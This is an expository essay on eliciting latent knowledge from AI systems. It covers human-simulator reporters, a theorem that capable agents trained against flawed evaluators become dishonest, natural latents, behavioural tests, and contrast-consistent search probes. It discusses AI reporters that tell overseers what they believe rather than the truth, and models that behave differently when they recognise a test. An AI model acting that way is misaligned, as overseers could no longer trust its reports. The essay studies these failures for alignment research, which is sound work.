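The name "Gödelizer" refers to Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. Logicians have since found systematic ways to construct such interpretations. A Gödelizer gives the same verdicts as a human simulator, although it is formally a translator that respects truth. It can use a new interpretation for every question. Designers could require a single interpretation for all questions, but that is hard to enforce if they don't know which interpretation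 the reporter is using.

Whether training would produce a Gödelizer is an open question. The two-step version seems wasteful, since the reporter already has its answer after the first step. A reporter might learn to construct convenient interpretations without predicting the teacher separately, but this is a conjecture. The worry has some basis, because unrestricted maps can match even an untrained network to an algorithm with high accuracy.

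### The predictor's beliefs or the truth

If it is too easy for answers to be true under some interpretation, an obvious response is to require that the reporter's answers be true of the actual vault. One objection is that this requires too much, because a reporter that always gives the truth must correct the predictor's errors, which means doing science of its own. Such a reporter would also be a poor guide to what the predictor believes. Suppose the predictor wrongly concludes that the diamond has gone and is about to seal the building. The reporter would answer that the diamond is there, and the people outside would not know why the doors were closing. On this argument, the reporter should give the predictor's beliefs under the intended interpretation, whether or not they are true.

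Finding that interpretation requires attention to the predictor's structure. Researchers could ask the reporter about particular parts of the network and train it on the answers of experts who have studied those parts. The experts could also trace each internal concept from its first appearance in training, because a term's history may help fix what it refers to, as the naming of a baby does for a person's name. But the reporter would also learn the experts' mistakes, and nobody can yet interpret a large network reliably.

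The disagreement with the 2021 report is smaller than it looks, because Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the model understands the question and knows that its answer is wrong. Their standard is therefore already about belief, although most of their remedies try to improve the labels, which are people's attempts at the truth. The argument for beliefs is also right about the judgment a reporter makes. A reporter that answers "The diamond is gone" because the predictor mistakenly concluded so is making the intended judgment, even though it is false.

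### Tracking the truth

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski looks for a definition of knowledge that a reporter could use. He starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account, on which a person knows a claim if her belief in it tracks the truth. This means that the claim is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true.

The word "would" causes trouble in these conditions. Suppose the predictor sees someone push the first domino in a long row and concludes that the last one will fall. To test this belief, one could imagine a hand holding up the last domino. The predictor would still expect it to fall, because it hasn't seen the hand, so by this test it never knew that the domino would fall. Demski therefore reads the conditions as claims about probability, which require "X" and "the reporter says X" to be highly correlated. He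 warns that this correlation must hold in use as well as in training. The warning is essential because a human simulator's answers correlate perfectly with the facts in the first three vault situations.

He then proposes a way of calculating the reporter's answers. Take a probability distribution that covers events in the world and the predictor's computation together. To answer a question, condition on the full record of the computation. In a constructed example, the camera has a 1% chance of being hacked. A certain pattern of activations occurs in 90% of cases with a hacked camera and in 0.1% of the others. When the pattern occurs, the probability of a hack is

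0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.90.

The video may look perfect, but the hack is visible in the computation that produced it. Finding numbers like 90% and 0.1% in general, however, requires already knowing how events described in human terms relate to the predictor's concepts, which was the original translation problem. Demski also considers using the probabilities that people would reach after unlimited thought about the predictor's computation. He argues that nobody could rationally prefer another reporter to one that gave these probabilities, because the people would already have taken the other reporter's answers into account. But he calls the proposal "a bit absurd", since it amounts to asking people to look inside the predictor and work out what information it has.

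In another of his ideas, which won one of the prizes, the reporter must also change the predictor's state to fit a supposition, such as that a thief entered at midnight. The predictor then recomputes everything that follows, and the reporter's other answers must change accordingly. A human simulator can't pass this test by looking only at the original video. But a bad reporter could write the supposition in a small part of the predictor's state, read it back for each question, and answer as a human who accepted the supposition would. Demski observes that such a reporter would look suspicious, because it would read the same place whatever the question was.

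### Meaning as what a symbol was optimised to reflect

In a later post, *Teleosemantics!*, Demski adopts a theory of meaning in which a symbol is about whatever it was optimised to reflect accurately. A map and a city each carry information about the other, but on this theory only the map is about the other, because the mapmaker adjusted it to fit the city. The theory also allows beliefs to be false. A blindfolded person who believes she is in London when she is in Paris may have a detailed picture of her surroundings that is wrong throughout. If her beliefs were about whatever they fitted best, it would be hard to explain why they are false beliefs about where she is.

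The theory is awkward to apply to the reporter. Training adjusted the reporter's answers to match the labels, and the labellers chose the labels to match the diamond. Whether "yes" is about the diamond or about the labellers' opinion depends on which of these steps determines its meaning. And since the direct translator and the human simulator could come from the same training on the same labels, the theory seems to give their answers the same meaning. Their meanings can differ only if the theory also takes into account what training selected the parts inside each reporter to do. Demski suggests that, for eliciting latent knowledge, people may care mostly about the information an answer carries and less about its intended meaning. The two reporters do differ in that respect, because only the translator's answer carries information about a perfect hack.

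### A formal version and an impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the problem into mathematics. They use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of cause and effect with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the reward it receives. The agent's decision here is its answer to a question about some variable Y, such as whether the sun was shining. A variable is observable for someone who has direct access to its value when deciding, and otherwise it is latent. The main definitions are:

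- An answer y is truthful if Y really has the value y.
- An answer y is honest if Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every other possible value ŷ, where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world.
- An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward under each of them.
- An evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator believes to be true. The human simulator is one example.

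A football referee who relies on linesmen can be honest without being truthful. If they are right 99% of the time and he repeats one of their mistakes, he has still given his best guess. A referee with perfect linesmen is also honest if he overrules them because he wrongly believes they were bribed, but here the error comes from his model of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent whose observations settle the answer and whose capability is above a certain threshold. Under these conditions, rewarding truth also rewards honesty, which partly answers the objection that truth is the wrong target.

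An evaluator's predictable mistakes can reward an agent for dishonesty. Suppose an engineer who grades an agent's judgments of computer code reliably misses one kind of bug. The agent then earns the most reward by calling code with that bug correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this during training. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since the agent can't predict them.

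Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In training, a reward for giving the most probable answer and a reward for agreeing with the evaluator give full marks to the same answers. An agent that always aims at agreement therefore performs perfectly in training, but it would repeat the evaluator's mistakes elsewhere. A training method that does not favour one robustly capable agent over another may produce this agent instead of an honest one.

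The theorem shows that methods of this kind can't be guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show how likely they are to fail. It also doesn't cover methods that have some reason to prefer one successful agent to another, such as those that favour simple functions or examine the agent's internal states. Contrast-consistent search tries to use internal evidence by looking in a model's activations for a feature that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Because of these limits on the theorem, the paper's title claims more than the theorem establishes. The proof formalises the tie between the two reporters that Christiano and colleagues had described.

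Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so they need no dictionary to translate between them. This makes their result more troubling, because it shows that a tie can remain even after someone has solved the translation problem.

### When two models must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) take a more hopeful approach in *Natural Latents*, which studies when the dictionary is certain to exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different concepts. They point out that concepts do seem to converge in practice. Small children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already picked out the likely meanings, and neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise.

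For Wentworth and Lorell, a latent is a variable that a model uses to explain what it observes. Alice's latent is Λ, and X₁ and X₂ are two observable parts of the world. They use three conditions:

- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob give every combination of values of X₁ and X₂ the same probability.
- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Bob's latent must satisfy this too.
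- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called natural. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately satisfies both. Measuring any reasonably large portion of the gas reveals the temperature of the rest, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motions in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in a distant one.

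The main theorem is that, given agreement and mediation, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when hers is natural. If hers is natural, each part of the world determines its value. Bob's latent contains all the information the two parts share, so it determines that value too. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent is a function of each only if it is redundant.

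The theorem also holds approximately. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly and each part of the world alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records which side came up more often in each batch. One batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other, so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

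Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss the vault, but their conditions apply to it. Let X₁ be the camera's picture and X₂ the reading of a scale under the pedestal. On ordinary days, either one shows whether the diamond is there, so redundancy holds. Suppose that thieves sometimes leave a fake that looks and weighs the same. Neither sensor can detect it, so redundancy fails for "the diamond is there". Mediation also fails, because the two readings are still correlated when we know the diamond is missing, since a fake makes both of them wrong. The concept that satisfies both conditions perfectly is "something that looks and weighs like the diamond is there", so with these observables the theorem guarantees a translation for that concept but not for "the diamond is there".

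The approximate version doesn't help much, because it limits Bob's average uncertainty, and an average is insensitive to the rare cases that matter most to the owner. Suppose that one in a thousand of the diamonds that both sensors show is a fake. Each sensor then leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the real diamond, so Bob's latent leaves at most about 0.023 bits. Bob could meet even this small limit if his only concept were the diamond's appearance, which would leave no more than 0.011 bits of uncertainty, and he would miss every fake.

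Choosing better observables would help. A real diamond and a fake differ in how they refract light, how well they resist scratching and what a jeweller will pay for them. If two separate groups of such facts each settle whether the diamond is real, and are otherwise unrelated, then "the diamond is there" comes much closer to being natural. "The diamond is safe" is harder because it also depends on what thieves may do next, and few present facts settle that on their own.

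Another obstacle is that the guarantee requires agreement. The designers want a reporter because the predictor foresees things that they can't, so the designers and the predictor will disagree about some observations. Alice and Bob need to agree only about the parts of the world under discussion, so the guarantee can still hold in plenty of ordinary cases, but it may fail for the complicated plans that people most want to ask about.

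Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the right answer is some function of the predictor's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words correspond to which latents. The human simulator's answer is also a function of the predictor's state, because it depends only on the actions and the predicted video. Training could therefore still produce the wrong function.

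## Which behavioural tests can separate two judgments

A test can separate two candidate judgments only if they predict different verdicts on it. The direct translator and the human simulator gave the same answers in three of the four vault scenarios, so a tester could never learn which reporter she had by repeating those three.

How strong the evidence is depends on how reliably the system gives the verdict that its judgment calls for. If A and B are the two candidates, then

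odds of A over B after the test = odds before × P(verdict | A) / P(verdict | B).

Suppose, in a constructed example, that a system slips 5% of the time. On an ordinary day, it answers "true" with probability 0.95 whether it judges the door or the sensor, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Now suppose the door is open, someone has tampered with the sensor, and the system has a photograph of the open door. It answers "false" with probability 0.95 if it judges the door and 0.05 if it judges the sensor. A "false" answer therefore multiplies the odds that it judges the door by 19, and a second one in an independent case would raise the total factor to 361. Ten more questions about the same tampered sensor may add little, because the system could repeat the same slip each time.

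### Plus and quus

A finite record of answers can fit two different rules equally well. Saul Kripke illustrated this in 1982 with "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If a woman has never added numbers as large as 57, all her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. But the rules differ on 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.

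Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that a speaker meant addition by "plus" all along. She might reply that she learned to add by counting two heaps together. The sceptic can respond that by "count" she may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was made from two heaps and one of them had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is always 5. The sceptic can reinterpret the words in any further explanation she offers in the same way.

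A tester has an easier task than the woman because the tester can ask for the sum of 68 and 57. An answer of 125 rules out quus, but not a rule that departs from addition at 1,000. For any finite list of sums, there is a rule that agrees with addition on the list and gives 5 everywhere else. The function leq() raised the same difficulty because its hidden limit could be any number. A finite test can therefore rule out only the rival rules that differ from addition on at least one of the sums tested, so it can't show that a system is adding.

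Most of these rivals are silly, and we could dismiss them by preferring simple rules. The sensor judgment is harder to dismiss this way because it's about as simple as the door judgment.

### How many random tests are enough

A tester who can't think of a rival judgment can still run random tests and hope to find a case where the two judgments diverge. If such cases make up a share p of the inputs, the probability that n random tests include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For the sensor that misreports once in a thousand, this gives the earlier estimate of about 3,000 checks.

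| Share of divergent cases | Random tests for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |
| none in the source of the tests | no number is enough |

The chance that randomly drawn tests will separate two judgments depends on how often the judgments give different answers across the source of the tests, which may differ from how often they do so in use. For example, quus matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If a tester draws all her sums from numbers below 57, even a million of them won't show whether a model is computing quus or adding.

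Random testing is still useful for estimating how often a system errs. If a system answers 2,995 random questions without an error, checked against a reliable answer key, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it errs on fewer than 1 in 1,000 questions from the same source. That may be enough for the owner of an ordinary building. But a tester who wants to know which judgment the system makes can learn as much from one well-chosen question as from thousands of random ones.

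### One hundred copies of the same model

Language researchers have built whole test sets from cases chosen because two judgments diverge on them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, and trained each one further (fine-tuned it) to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and in the order of the training examples.

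On the standard benchmark, the 100 copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. A tester who saw only these results would probably conclude that the copies were all the same system.

The second test set, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which certain crude rules for judging entailment give the wrong answer. One such rule is to answer "entails" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The rule correctly finds that "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" entails "The judges saw the athlete". But it also finds that "The doctor visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctor", which is false. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, when guessing would have scored 50%.

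The two candidate judgments also differ in logical form. The judgment that one sentence entails another is a claim about every possible situation, while the rival judgment is a claim about every word on a short list. A copy that scores 0.0% is following something very like the word rule. A copy that scores 66.2% is harder to classify. It beats guessing but still gets a third of very easy cases wrong, so it may mix the two rules or use a different one.

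According to a later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping the copies by their results on these word-overlap sentences gives nearly the same two groups as grouping them by the basin in which their connection strengths lie. A basin is a region of settings with low training error, separated from other such regions by settings with higher error. This suggests that the copies learned two kinds of solution, rather than learning one solution more or less well.

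BERT is old and small by current standards, so its scores are not a good guide to present models. The design is still useful because it shows that natural training data, not altered to hide the intended rule, can be consistent with two judgments, and that which one a model learns can then depend on chance.

### The same claim under "not", "or", "if" and "possibly"

HANS changes the facts or the word order, while another kind of test keeps the facts fixed and puts the claim inside a longer sentence. In this constructed example, it's an ordinary day, the door is locked and the sensor reads "locked". The sensor column shows the answers of a system that takes "the door is locked" to mean that the sensor reads "locked".

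| Question | System that judges the door | System that judges the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Is the door locked? | yes | yes |
| Is it false that the door is locked? | no | no |
| Is the door locked or the window open? | yes | yes |
| If someone unplugged the sensor, would the door still be locked? | yes | no |
| Could the door be open while the sensor reads "locked"? | yes | no |

The verdicts on sentences with "not" and "or" depend only on the verdicts on the parts, so they can't separate two judgments that agree about the parts. These verdicts do help to establish that the system uses "not" and "or" in the normal way. The last two questions are about situations other than the present one, so they let the tester check a case where the two judgments differ, without anyone touching the sensor.

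These tests work only if the system handles the added words properly and makes the same judgment inside the longer sentence as outside it. A language model could follow the sensor whenever it reports on the door, and still answer the last question correctly because it was trained on a lot of text about doors.

Research on conditionals and modal words such as "might" and "must" gives some reason for caution. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) found that every model they tested made basic mistakes, and that even the best models contradicted themselves when judging related inferences.

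Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 more recent models, most of them open-weight, on 14,320 questions about "probably", "might" and "must". One valid pattern is the inference from "Savir is probably going to be at the party" to "Savir might be at the party". One invalid pattern is the inference from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B", which fails because a conjunction can be less probable than either of its parts.

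Ten of the thirteen inference patterns are valid, so a model that always answered "yes" would get about 77% of them right when the question is affirmative. Hasan and colleagues therefore also asked negated versions, which reverse the right answer. They scored each model by its accuracy where "yes" is right or its accuracy where "no" is right, whichever was lower, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance. Most favoured "yes" or "no" regardless of the inference.

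Accuracy also differed by as much as 64 percentage points between equivalent wordings, such as asking whether a conclusion is "incorrect" and asking whether it is "not correct". English usage may explain part of the gap. "Is it not probable that she will come?" often invites a "yes", so a model that agrees may be responding to the phrasing and ignoring the logic. A tester who uses only one wording can easily mistake a habitual response to that wording for a judgment.

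A wrong verdict on a negated sentence doesn't show that the model missed the negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared the scores that models give to a right and a wrong continuation of a prompt, with and without "not". Most models were nearly perfect on the positive prompts, but all did significantly worse on the negated ones. Even so, the "not" changed their internal scores consistently. Removing components that appeared to supply a shortcut improved the answers, which suggests that the models had a mechanism for negation but something else was overriding it.

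### Four readings of "not"

*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026), the most careful of the recent negation studies, investigates the meaning of "not" itself. It compares four readings that logicians and programmers use when a set of rules doesn't settle everything. In a constructed example, the door is locked if the window is not locked, and the window is locked if the door is not locked. There are two consistent ways to satisfy these rules, with only the door locked or only the window locked.

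| Reading of "not" | How it treats the rules | Is the door locked? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation as failure | "not P" holds if the attempt to prove P fails | the attempt never ends |
| Well-founded | sentences caught in such a loop get a third value | undefined |
| Credulous | accepts what is true on at least one consistent solution | yes |
| Skeptical | accepts only what is true on every consistent solution | no |

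Without the second rule there is no loop, nothing supports the claim that the window is locked, and all four readings make the door locked. A benchmark made only of loop-free rules can't show which reading a model uses. Bao and colleagues kept some loop-free programs as controls and matched them with looped programs of similar size. They generated 120 programs and used logic software to find the right answer on every reading. Each model got every program five times, four times with a named reading and once with none.

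When the prompt named the reading, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. The model o4-mini was right 94.8% of the time, and most of its errors were answering "false" when the correct answer was "undefined". Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading. Shuffling the rules, which doesn't affect the logic, changed the open models' answers in more than half the cases.

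When no reading was named, the two frontier models agreed with each other on all 120 programs. They gave a definite answer if the loop had at least one consistent solution and all such solutions gave the same answer. Otherwise, they answered that it couldn't be determined. By that description, none of the four readings matches their default on every program. Their perfect scores show that they can follow a reading on request, but don't show what "not" means in their answers when nobody specifies it.

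The programs are artificial and the main test used one level of difficulty, so the 100% result may not carry over to a complicated contract or benefits rulebook. Still, it's no longer safe to assume that the logical words are what current frontier models will get wrong in a test.

### Using the concept in a new task

A reasoning shortcut can stay hidden until someone reuses the concepts for another purpose, as with the ambulance that may ignore red lights. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned reuse into a general test. They train a model on one task, fine-tune it on small amounts of data from new tasks that depend on the same underlying facts, and look at how it extrapolates.

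Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse, and Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. In their main example, which recalls this history, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

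They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. For orbits in our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and distance did not appear. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

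The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. The judgments "the planet continues along its ellipse" and "the planet moves as the force requires" therefore predict the same positions, and the orbits alone could not distinguish them. The predictions would differ if a heavy planet pulled a nearby one off its ellipse, but the simulation included no such cases.

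The same study found a similar substitution in the board game Othello, where different boards can allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one. It had apparently kept little more of the board than it needed to predict the next move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with the planets to how the model's input was encoded. The original encoding split each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, without representing which bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates, added noise during training to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the transformers received as input.

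| Past positions visible | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The figures show how well linear probes could read each quantity from the network's activations. A network given two positions can work out where the planet is and how fast it is moving, the quantities needed to apply Newton's law, while a network given a hundred can fit an ellipse. The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so a tester who ranked the two by accuracy would have preferred the network whose method was further from Newton's law.

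Given this reply, the 2025 result is evidence about one model and one way of encoding positions, and it doesn't establish that transformers can't represent forces. Another weakness of new-task tests is that fine-tuning changes the model being tested. If the fine-tuned model fails, it may lack the concept, or it may have the concept in a form that a little extra training doesn't pick up.

### Defining a concept and applying it

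A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked whether the same holds for language models. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts possible examples and definitions into valid and invalid, and write f\* for the correct one. A keystone set S is a small set of questions that no human gets entirely right unless her interpretation is f\*. A model has "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages of the story, if

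f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*.

The quus problem applies to exams too, because a finite set of correct answers fits more than one rule. Exams still work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If models misunderstand in other ways, a model may pass an exam that rules out every human error and still misunderstand the subject.

The experiment covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and seven models from 2024 and early 2025. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then looked at how often a model that had defined a concept correctly went wrong in using it:

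| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something to make or unmake an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate there, so that a score of 1 would correspond to guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

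A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. That is fair for the first row, but the critique also halves the other two, which the original caption doesn't describe as doubled. Its better points are that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human results for comparison. Without them, we can't tell whether a 40% failure rate is peculiar to models. The critique's guess is that people would do better than the models did, and it treats the results as some evidence of poor generalisation.

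*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more general objection to this style of argument, that failures on selected tasks don't show that a capacity is absent altogether. That is right, but a tester may not need to show total absence. If a model's use of "sunk cost fallacy" departs from its own definition in a quarter of cases, she can't assume the definition describes how the model will judge.

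A model could misapply a concept because its version of the concept is consistent but mistaken, or because it has no consistent concept at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a fresh conversation whether it was an example. The two answers disagreed in about 2% of cases for o3-mini and 32% for GPT-4o, the lowest and highest rates (reported as 0.03 and 0.64 on a doubled scale). If a model contradicts itself about a third of the time, no single interpretation fits all its answers, and the question of which of two judgments it makes may have no answer.

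Even when a model produces and checks answers consistently, it may be checking something other than the reasoning. In an example from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to evaluate a student's solution with scrambled steps. It solved the problem itself, found that the student's numbers matched, and largely disregarded the disorder. Its "correct" was closer to "the answer is the one I get" than to "this reasoning supports the answer". A model making either judgment would give well-ordered solutions the same marks, but scrambling the steps separates the two.

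### The smiley-face dispute

In a thought experiment from 2008, an AI learns from examples what smiles are and then tries to produce them. It might make vast numbers of microscopic smiley faces out of molecules. People see at once that these aren't the smiles they wanted, but the training examples don't rule them out, because none of them shows a molecular smiley face. The thought experiment was meant to show that the boundaries of a category like "smile" or "good" depend on a great many human values, and that no set of training examples marks all of those boundaries.

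Language models now classify this case correctly. When asked whether it would be good to cover the world with tiny molecular smiley faces, they answer no. Critics of the thought experiment think this refutes it, because ordinary training did teach models the boundary.

Defenders reply that training rewarded these models for answers that people rate highly, and "no" is such an answer, so a system that aimed only for high ratings would also give it. Critics answer that this assumes the model aims for ratings, which is disputed, and that a system could hardly predict the ratings without having learned where people draw the distinction.

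Three candidate judgments are in play:

- Anything shaped like a smile counts as a smile of the kind people want.
- Molecular smiley faces are not what people want.
- People would approve of the answer "no".

The correct answer is strong evidence against the first, and the critics are right that many people in 2008 would have expected it to be harder to get. It doesn't help us choose between the second and the third, because both predict "no". Those two differ in the same way as the direct translator and the human simulator, and separating them requires a case in which people would approve of the wrong answer.

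The answer also does not show what the system would do if it were acting and nobody had asked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), discussing how models reason about other people's beliefs, lists three explanations for a gap between knowing and doing. The model may lack the capacity, it may have the capacity but use it only when the situation looks like a test question, or it may represent the right facts without connecting them to its choice of action. A correct verbal answer is evidence against the first explanation but does little to confirm or rule out the other two. As a test, the survey recommends altering a model's represented beliefs in the middle of a game such as Hanabi, where players must reason about what others know without being asked to, and checking whether its moves change.

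A purely behavioural version would give the system a task in which something like the molecular faces would earn a high score, without asking the system whether they are a good idea. But if the system can recognise that it's being tested, it may behave differently than it does in use. The tests then never sample the cases that matter, and the last row of the sample-size table gives the number needed.

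### Classifiers that agree on all the available data

Sometimes a tester can name both candidate judgments but has no case in which they differ. In 2024, researchers constructed a small example with the language model Pythia-70M. They trained a classifier on top of it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. "This person is a professor" and "this person is a man" therefore had the same correct answer for every biography in that data.

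The researchers had also set aside a balanced set, which included men and women from both professions. On this set, the classifier's output matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession 62% of the time. A perfect gender detector would have matched the profession 50% of the time, so the classifier had mostly learned gender. The researchers could not have discovered this from its answers on the unbalanced data, because a perfect profession classifier would have given the same answers there.

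A tester in this position may also have biographies of female professors and male nurses, without knowing which person has which job. She can then run two classifiers on them and find out where they disagree, but not which is right. If she has only the original biographies, she can't find out that they disagree.

Anyone could collect the missing cases for professors and nurses. It is much harder to collect them for a classifier of what is true and a classifier of what people believe, because these disagree only where people are wrong, as do the direct translator and the human simulator.

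These classifiers are less alike than Block's machine and the person it imitates, since they would behave differently on some inputs that exist. But they behave identically on all the data the tester has.

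## Whether probes of a model's activations find truth

A probe learns to predict labels from a model's activations. If the labels fit both "this is true" and "people believe this", we can't tell which of the two the probe has found. Some researchers have therefore tried to search the activations without labels for a feature that has the logical properties of truth, regardless of what people believe.

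### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", it works as follows:

1. Append "Yes" to one copy of the question and "No" to another. One text in this "contrast pair" is true and the other false, but the method doesn't use the information about which is which.
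2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text, and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. Without this step, the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, to be read as the probability that the text is true.

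Call the two numbers p⁺ and p⁻. Training makes the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

- Consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- Confidence: [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always gives 0.5 meets this condition, but its confidence penalty is 0.25. Giving 0 to both texts removes the confidence penalty but makes the consistency penalty 1. Both penalties are zero only when the probe gives 1 to one text and 0 to the other. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a language model other than truth would behave like this.

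They tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test data, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. In the most encouraging test, they put wrongly answered questions before the real one. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations still carried the right answer when its output had become less reliable.

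CCS does not determine which end of its scale means "true". The rule for negation stays the same when true and false are swapped, so a probe that reverses every answer has exactly the same consistency penalty. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling was more accurate on the test set, which requires knowing some answers and makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy. They note that conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels. A true statement joined to a false one with "and" is false, so the probe should score it like other false statements.

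### Why any yes-or-no feature passes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS penalties alone give no reason to expect a probe to find truth. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, a probe that gives h to the "Yes" text and 1 − h to the "No" text has a total penalty of zero.

Two questions are enough to show how this works. The table lists the probe's outputs for each contrast pair, with the "Yes" text first.

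| Feature | Are cats mammals? | Are penguins mammals? | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer is "yes" | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| The question mentions a bird | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The question mentions an animal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The question mentions a fish | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

For the bird feature and the question about cats, the sum is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + [min(0, 1)]² = 0. The other cells are calculated the same way. The last two probes respond only to the word "Yes" or "No", and subtracting the averages should prevent this. But with n questions there are 2ⁿ features, and only one of them gives the right answer to every question.

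A second theorem covers probes whose probabilities fall between 0 and 1. If one probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 to a contrast pair, another can give 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency penalty at 0.01. The original confidence penalty slightly favours low numbers, so Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected one that treats high and low numbers alike. With that correction, reversing a probe's answers to any chosen questions leaves its total penalty unchanged.

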